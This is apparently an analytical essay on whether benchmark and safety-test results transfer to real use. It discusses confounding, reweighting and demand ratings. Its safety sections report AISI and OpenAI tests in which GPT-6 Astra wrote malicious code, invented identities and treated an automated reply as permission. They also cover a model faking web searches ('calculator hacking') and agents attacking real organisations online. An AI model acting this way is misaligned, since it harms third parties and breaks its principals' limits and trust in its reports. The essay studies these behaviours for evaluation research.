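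The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The requests and the model matched those in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay itself, for example from tools that responded differently. Differences introduced by the replay accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay used a different sampling system from the live product, a problem they have since addressed.

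The largest errors therefore came more from flaws in the replay than from changes in what users asked. But all these models belonged to one series and did similar work. The sample also left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden increase in what a model can do. Forecasts were worse when they used older requests from a different source. They were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data.

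Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and services, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 internal Codex tasks, the team instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses. A judge based on GPT-5.4, asked to pick the real record from a pair, at first chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A stronger model might still notice differences that this judge missed.

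### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 28 September 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which describes a test of OpenAI's model before its release. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

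Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a supply chain attack that Astra carried out entirely in simulation. AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. Astra then proposed the attack, wrote malicious code for a third-party program, and invented identities to submit it. It won the reviewer's trust with harmless contributions and supportive comments from other fake accounts.

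Both models were tested in the same setting, so a different mix of scenarios can't have produced the gap. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The gap could still reflect skill as well as willingness, because the figures count completed attacks and Sol may have tried and failed more often. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test, Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run and Sol in none. But Astra also carried out more unsanctioned attack activity in general, such as creating fake identities, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

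Astra often asked for permission, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of Astra's attacks, so its 29.2% depends partly on a reply that the other models never received. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, and this could also differ between models.

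Neither figure measures the rate of attacks in ordinary use, where few tasks involve hacking, even fewer begin with a record of failure, and the classifiers are on. If one task in 10,000 resembled AISI's scenario and Astra behaved the same way, those tasks would add about three attacks per 100,000 tasks. The attack rate also depends on the instructions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which draws on OpenAI's system card for the model, reports 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access and 2 in 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it. It is unclear why the 12% rate is so far below 29.2%. The thirtyfold difference between Socket's two rates is much larger than the nearly fivefold difference between Astra and Sol.

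In other scenarios, the two models rank in the opposite order. OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and OpenAI's tests support this. The table combines AISI's result with OpenAI's test results, as reported by Socket and the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*. The second row shows results from a honeypot, a trap that gives a model a chance to misbehave.

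| Scenario | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| ExploitGym honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Harmful instructions from other agents on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated Codex tasks | 0.13% (73 cases) | 0.06% (34 cases) |

On a test that mixed the first two scenarios, Astra would have the lower rate unless AISI's scenario made up more than about 71% of the runs. The Codex tasks are the closest of the four to ordinary work, at least inside OpenAI, and both models' rates there are far lower than the highest rates in the other rows. Less serious misbehaviour was about equally common in the two models. The LessWrong post argues that OpenAI trained Astra out of particular bad behaviours without fixing an underlying problem, and that little else could explain the pattern. Astra's greater skill at hacking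 could also explain its high rate in AISI's test, but not why it improved on Sol so much more in the honeypot than in the Codex tasks.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even a very low rate of misbehaviour can matter when a model answers billions of requests. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test.

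Their method starts from a request's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sampling many responses or, for a specific output, by reading it from the model's own token probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

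where C and k are constants. They estimate these from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the curve to larger n.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 0.1% and one in 1,000 reaches 1%. A tenfold increase in n has then reduced −log Q by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each further tenfold increase reduces it by the same proportion, one request in 10,000 reaches about 4.6% and one in 100,000 reaches about 13%. A developer would then expect a deployment with 100,000 requests to include one that produces the behaviour about one time in eight, although no request in the test did so more than about one time in 100.

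Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From at most 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the sampled requests underestimated this probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. They also applied their method to unrequested misbehaviour, using system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

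The forecast assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Suppose a developer tests only chat requests, but after release one in 1,000 requests comes through a new tool, and the model misbehaves in half of those. A million requests would produce about 500 failures from the tool alone. Testing more chat requests would make the forecast for chat more precise but would not reveal any of the tool failures. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, but they note that attackers adapt their requests to the model and that users put more capable models to new uses.

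When developers know which situations are risky, they can test those more heavily and then weight the results by how often each situation occurs in real use, as Williams and colleagues suggest. This helps only with situations that the test includes.

### Tests that show a behaviour is possible

Researchers who build extreme scenarios can reply that they want to find out whether a model will ever do something, and that one clear case is enough. AISI took this position after an incident in July 2026. In 10 of the 122 runs of a hacking exercise that AISI conducted with several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to OpenAI, the instructions had named the simulated networks the agents could attack, but the agents had internet access so that they could download tools.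 AISI wrote that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and that this alone warranted attention.

The reply is sound for claims about possibility. Whatever the mix of scenarios, ten cases refute the claim that the models would never do this, and they justify closer monitoring. A simulation supports a narrower claim. With its classifiers off, Astra showed that it could carry out a supply-chain attack without being asked to, but the test did not establish that the released product would get past its safeguards. AISI said only that the model could possibly attempt the behaviour outside a simulation.

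The reply doesn't cover claims about how often a behaviour occurs, which model is safer in use or whether a new version has improved, because these all depend on the mix of scenarios. It also doesn't cover claims that a behaviour is absent. If a model never misbehaves in 500 runs, its true rate on those scenarios could still be as high as about 0.6%, and its rate on others could be anything. For example, Astra's rate was 0% in the honeypot but 29.2% in AISI's simulation.

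Unrepresentative tests can still help developers fix a problem. OpenAI says an evaluation should reflect the distribution and length of real tasks, yet it built adversarial tests from incidents it had already seen. It reports that models which did better on these tests also behaved more safely in production. But tests made from old incidents may miss new kinds of failure, and AISI calls finding these new failures an urgent and open technical question. Replayed conversations can sometimes help find them. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before it reached users in GPT-5.1, though this is only one behaviour, and a relatively common one.

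## What the cases share and how far their results transfer

In every case in the table, the tester controlled one variable while another property of the inputs also affected the result. In the last column, which names the fault, "poor proxy" means that the controlled variable doesn't track difficulty for the system under test, and "noisy control" means that the tester matched items on an error-prone measurement.

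| Case | Controlled or compared | Left free | Size of the effect | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas with constant literal probability | Number of variables | Clause length | One guess succeeds 1.1% of the time at 10 variables, 99.7% at 50 | Confounding |
| DPLL on random 3-SAT | Number of variables | Clause density | Going from 100 to 400 variables multiplies the work by 43,000 or by 21 | Effect modification |
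| Language models on 75-variable formulas | Clause density | Share of satisfiable formulas | Accuracy falls from about 100% to about 0% | Confounding |
| Tseitin formulas | Proof length | Unknown, perhaps the formula's appearance | Shorter proofs: +20 points for one model, −32 for another | Poor proxy |
| River Crossing | Number of pairs | Boat capacity | 11 crossings for three pairs, 9 for four | Confounding |
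| Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing | Number of moves | Amount of search | Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a 31-move tower but failed an 11-move crossing | Poor proxy |
| CogniLoad | Number of updates | Distractor density | EXAONE leads Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 9 points or trails by 21 | Effect modification |
| PredicateLongBench | Number of tokens | Placement of decoys | Claude Opus 4.6 scores 98% or 1% | Poor proxy |
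| Rebuilt ImageNet test | Measured selection frequency | True selection frequency | About 8 of the 11.7 points lost | Noisy control |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Human working time | Kind of work | 79% or 25% success | Possible confounding |
| Jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B | Attack method | Responses per request | 89% with 392 responses, 31% with one | Confounding |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Model | Scenario | Astra's rate is 23 points higher or 55 lower | Effect modification |

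The rows use different units, so they don't show which fault does the most damage. Many also come from researchers who were looking for such effects, so they don't show how common the faults are.

Each fault needs a different remedy. Reweighting removes confounding by a recorded property but not effect modification, which requires separate results for each value of that property. A poor proxy for difficulty needs to be replaced with another measure, and a noisy control variable needs more measurements or a statistical correction.

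### Applying a result to new inputs

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) examines when a result is transportable, meaning that researchers can apply it to a population other than the one they studied. In its main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, researchers can weight the Los Angeles effects by New York's age distribution to get New York's average effect.

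The same calculation works for a benchmark. Let R(z) be a model's success rate on items of kind z, and let P*(z) be the share of that kind among the new inputs. The predicted success rate is

$$R^* = \sum_z R(z)\,P^*(z)$$

This calculation is standardisation, with weights taken from the new inputs. It is valid only if R(z) is the same for the benchmark's items and the new inputs (invariance) and the benchmark includes every kind of item that occurs among the new inputs (coverage).

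Suppose a benchmark asks questions about folders of contracts. A model answers 90% correctly when a folder holds one version of a contract and 60% when it holds two. The benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds of folder, so the model scores 75%. A law firm with one version in 80% of its folders and two in the rest can expect 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%, provided its contracts are otherwise as difficult as the benchmark's.

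Another firm has one version in 50% of its folders, two in 30% and at least five in 20%. The benchmark has no folders of the last kind, so R(z) is unknown for them. The tested kinds contribute 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 63 points, and the untested kind could add anything from 0 to 20. The benchmark therefore shows only that the firm's success rate will be between 63% and 83%. Leaving out the untested folders and rescaling the rest would give 79%, but that figure looks too high because the success rate drops from 90% with one version to 60% with two.

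*A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) gives a similar rule for clinical trials. If a characteristic changes the effect of a treatment, its range in the target population must lie within its range in the trial. A forecast for texts or tasks longer than any in the benchmark breaks this rule and depends on the fitted curve continuing in the same way.

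### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

A benchmark with full coverage can still fail the invariance condition. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't change how people respond to the treatment. Suppose the two cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers become proficient at a younger age. Then the average effect in Los Angeles also holds in New York, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If the difference in proficiency instead reflects a difference in age, the Los Angeles average doesn't apply to New York. Proficiency data alone aren't enough to tell which situation holds.

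Text length can be a proxy of this kind. Suppose contradictory statements lower a model's accuracy, length has no effect, and only the long documents in a benchmark contain contradictions. The model scores 90% on the short documents and 40% on the long ones. For a collection in which 80% of the documents are long, the formula predicts 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50%. But if the collection's long documents are novels without contradictions, the model will score 90%.

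People who test language models have an advantage over epidemiologists, who can't change a patient's age, because they can edit the inputs. Liu, for example, could replace the filler in a text while keeping its length fixed. Such an experiment shows directly which property affects the score.

When the system under test affects z, the weights must reflect the distribution of z under that system. In another example from Pearl and Bareinboim, z is a biological marker that the treatment changes, so the weights must reflect its distribution among treated people. Whether an answer reaches the token limit is a similar property, because some models write much more than others. A forecast for a new model should therefore use that model's rate of reaching the limit rather than its predecessor's.

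Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, also list the requirement that researchers measure outcomes the same way in both populations and that taking part in the study not change the effect. A benchmark breaks this requirement if its judge applies a different standard than users do, or if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers would rather list threats to a result than state the assumptions under which it holds, because explicit assumptions invite criticism. In their method, the analyst marks on a diagram every mechanism that may differ between the populations. The analyst assumes that the unmarked mechanisms are the same, and if every mechanism is marked, nothing transfers. A benchmark paper could similarly state that success depends on the number of contract versions and on nothing else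 that differs between the benchmark and its intended use. Other researchers could test that claim, unlike a general warning that results may not generalise.

### From random inputs to practical ones

Results on random formulas meet neither condition for transfer to practical formulas. Suppose a researcher measures a solver's work on random 3-SAT at each clause density and weights the results by how often each density occurs among practical formulas. Coverage fails because random 3-SAT almost never produces formulas made only of Horn clauses. Invariance fails because density tracks difficulty within one generator but not necessarily across generators. For example, a formula that encodes a factoring problem can be very hard at a density where random formulas are easy.

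Questions written for people can have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters*, a review by Bean and colleagues, gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers. Testers could fix this gap in coverage by changing the numbers in the questions.

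OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations came much closer to meeting both conditions, because the test items were real requests from the same product. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the live system, which violated the condition that outcomes be measured in the same way.

### From solvers to language models

Applying results from classical solvers to language models changes the system as well as the inputs. The transport formula reweights one system's results, so it can't convert a solver's conflicts into a model's errors. At most, the order of difficulty could carry over, but in Verma's tests on Tseitin formulas even that order varied between models. Renaming the variables also changed Llama 3.3's answers without changing the length of the shortest proof, so a set of parameters that is sufficient for proof length is not sufficient for that model.

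Invariance therefore fails for the formulas that researchers have tested. Coverage is also incomplete because the tests included no large differences in proof length. The experimental method transfers better than the results because researchers can hold size fixed and vary one property at a time for any system. The properties that affect solvers are reasonable ones to try first.

Using difficulty for people to judge difficulty for models raises the same problem. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) discusses GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Experts did four times as well as non-experts on its most difficult questions but only twice as well on easier ones. Language models scored about the same on both subsets, according to the benchmark's developers. Fodor infers that models probably answer the questions in a different way from people. But guessing would score 25%, and if the models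 scored only a little above that, a real difference between the subsets would have been hard to detect.

Human working time tracks difficulty better on METR's tasks, but not evenly, since Fithian found that difficulty is flat across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

### From capability tests to safety tests

Attackers adapt their requests to the model, so P*(z) is different for each model and no fixed set of weights is correct. Coverage also fails whenever an attacker invents a jailbreak that the test didn't include.

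Tests for unrequested misbehaviour can fail the invariance condition if models recognise that they are being tested. This is less of a risk for capability tests, although a model could deliberately underperform on one.

A misbehaviour rate depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Counting attempted and successful attacks separately would help testers distinguish the two.

### Factorial designs, matched pairs and separate results

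A factorial design includes items for every combination of its factors' levels, so it covers those factors and prevents confounding among them. The number of items it needs depends on what the tester wants to estimate. Four factors with five levels each make 625 combinations, which require 2,500 items at four per combination. Each level of a factor then has 500 items, enough to estimate an average success rate near 50% to within about 4.4 points.

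If the factors interact, the transport formula requires an estimate of R(z) for each combination, and four items are far too few for that. Estimating each rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 items per combination, or 62,500 in total. A program can easily generate that many puzzles, but long agent tasks are expensive to run. Rebuilding gotree with Claude Opus 4.7 cost $251, and at that price even 2,500 runs would cost about $630,000.

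Studying a property takes less work with matched pairs, which are two versions of an item that differ only in that property. Any other property that is the same in both versions can't confound the comparison, even if nobody has thought of it. The measured effect may still differ for other items, and some edits change more than one property. Translating formulas into vertex cover, for instance, also made the problems longer. Two separately collected items with the same measured difficulty are not a matched pair in this sense, as the noisy matching in the rebuilt ImageNet test showed.

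Reporting results separately for each kind of item takes almost no extra work if the items are already labeled. Users can then put their own share of each kind into the transport formula. The separate results are less precise, though. A score of 50% on 1,000 items has a margin of error of about 3 points, but if the items fall into ten equal groups, each group's margin is about 10 points.

Labeling items by kind is not enough when a kind is rare. If a kind makes up 1% of the possible items, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten items of that kind. A benchmark builder can deliberately collect 100 and still give them a weight of 1% in the overall score. Degtiar and Rose describe how researchers can do the equivalent in trials by selecting participants from groups that are likely to respond differently.

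### Rating items on many demands

Labels made for one benchmark rarely fit another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces 18 scales for rating the demands of any text item. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in existing sources, and volume, which is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete the item. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

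Each scale has a written rubric for levels from 0 to 5 or above. A question about another person's false belief, for example, might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and the rated collection is called ADeLe. On a sample of items, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus ratings of five people.

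A benchmark's demand profile is the number of items at each level of each scale, and it can reveal possible confounding. A civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time instead cover too narrow a range of demands to show how models' performance changes as the task gets harder.

The volume scale separates long tasks from difficult ones. Ten simple additions scored as one item need no more quantitative skill than one addition, but a model that gets each right 95% of the time will get all ten right about 60% of the time. Adding disks makes Tower of Hanoi harder in a similar way.

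Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to estimate a model's ability on each scale, defined as the level at which the model would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, and its average accuracy on the items used for this estimate was 62%. Repeating the 699 items at level 5 another 500 times would lower the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

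This makes the estimate independent of how many items the benchmark has at each level of that scale, but the other demands can still influence it. For each level, Zhou and colleagues use only items on which no other demand is higher, yet two items at level 4 for science knowledge can require very different amounts of reasoning. The estimated ability could therefore change if a new benchmark combined the demands differently.

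The ratings can also predict whether a model will solve an individual item. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models and measured how often the predictor gave a higher probability of success to an item the model solved than to one the model failed. Random guessing would score 0.5. The predictors averaged 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new tasks (0.79), and training it took 300 hours per model, compared with four seconds for a predictor based on the ratings.

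Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline on new benchmarks mainly to combinations of demands that were missing from the training data, which is a failure of coverage. A failure of invariance could also cause the decline if the new benchmarks differed in some property that the scales don't measure. To test this, researchers could check whether the predictions also got worse for new items whose ratings closely matched those of training items.

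The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The strongest model in the 2025 preprint was OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues already had too few very difficult items for the best models, so testing current models would require harder items. The scales also measure demands on ability rather than a model's tendency to misbehave. A co-author's post, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, describes extending them to such tendencies as future work.

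### Properties that nobody has listed

Word frequency, clause order, the date in a prompt and countless other properties might affect a model, and sceptics can reasonably object that no benchmark can control them all.

*Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) explains that the transport formula requires only the variables that both change the treatment's effect and have different distributions in the two populations. Similarly, a property matters for a benchmark score only if it affects success and its distribution differs between the test and the intended use. Clause order affects language models, but a tester can ignore it if the formulas in both the test and the intended use are in random order. A tester can also ignore a difference in the topics of word problems if topic doesn't affect the model's success.

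A short list may also be enough in practice. Zhou and colleagues report that their six most informative ratings predicted success nearly as well as all 19. But they found those six using items from existing benchmarks, and success in a new use could depend on something else.

Random assignment helps keep unlisted properties from biasing an effect measured within a test. If a tester randomly decides which prompts include a certain instruction, the prompts with and without it will be balanced on their other properties, on average. The result can still fail to transfer, because an unlisted property might make the instruction more effective in real use than in the test.

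Nobody can prove that a list includes everything relevant. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) calls access to all the relevant variables "probably the most important assumption" for applying a trial's results elsewhere. But testers can check a prediction on a small sample of the new inputs. The law firm with a predicted success rate of 84% could try the model on 100 of its own folders. A result of 65%, with a margin of error of about 9 points, would show that the prediction had left out something relevant. A result of 80% would be consistent with the prediction, but the prediction could still be off by several points.

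### How common the problem is

The broadest evidence comes from Bean and colleagues, who searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of these used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

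The review also recorded how benchmark builders chose their items. In 12.3% of cases, they relied only on data that was easy to obtain. The paper first reports that another 27.0% relied partly on such data, but later gives 27.0% as the total, so the overall share is unclear. Builders used random sampling at least partly in 17.1% of cases. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so small differences between these percentages are unreliable.

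None of these figures shows how many benchmarks confound size or difficulty with another property. Using easily available data may make confounding more likely, but random sampling doesn't prevent it. If most long documents in an archive are contracts and most short ones are letters, a random sample will have the same pattern. A model's average score on that sample will be right for the archive, but a comparison of long and short documents will still mix length with type.

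Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured something closer to the mix of items. Their measure, called Harmony, is meant to show how evenly a model performs across groups of similar items. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is defined as

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i\propto w_i\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right]$$

Here k is the number of groups, wᵢ is a group's share of the items, aᵢ is the model's accuracy on that group, and μ is the overall accuracy. The pᵢ add up to 1, and b is based on the typical spread of accuracy between groups, with a minimum of 2 points. Groups that are very small or far from the average get little weight, which lowers H.

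Across 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found wide variation in Harmony. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, has far more items on biology than on physics, chemistry and geography. A model that is good at biology could therefore score high despite weaknesses in the other subjects.

High Harmony does not guarantee similar accuracy across groups, because b grows with the spread of the accuracies. Three equal-sized groups with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% have a Harmony of 0.98, and so do three with 72%, 70% and 68%. Two equal-sized groups always have a Harmony of 1. Uneven group sizes have a clearer effect. Two groups with the same accuracy have a Harmony of 0.72 if one holds 80% of the items and the other 20%.

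Harmony doesn't measure confounding with difficulty either. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are easy biology questions and half are hard physics questions. If the items are grouped by subject, Harmony is 1, but nobody can tell whether a lower score on the physics questions comes from their difficulty or their subject.

The ADeLe ratings provide more direct evidence, though they don't show how many benchmarks are affected. Across the 20 benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found that atypicality and volume were highly correlated with other demands. Items that take people longer therefore tend to differ in what else they require, so a benchmark graded by human time could easily confound time with those other demands. Some of the correlation may be unavoidable, because problems with more reasoning steps take longer. To count the affected benchmarks, researchers would have to rate the items in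 each one, check whether the other demands change with its difficulty grades, and recalculate the scores with a fixed mix.
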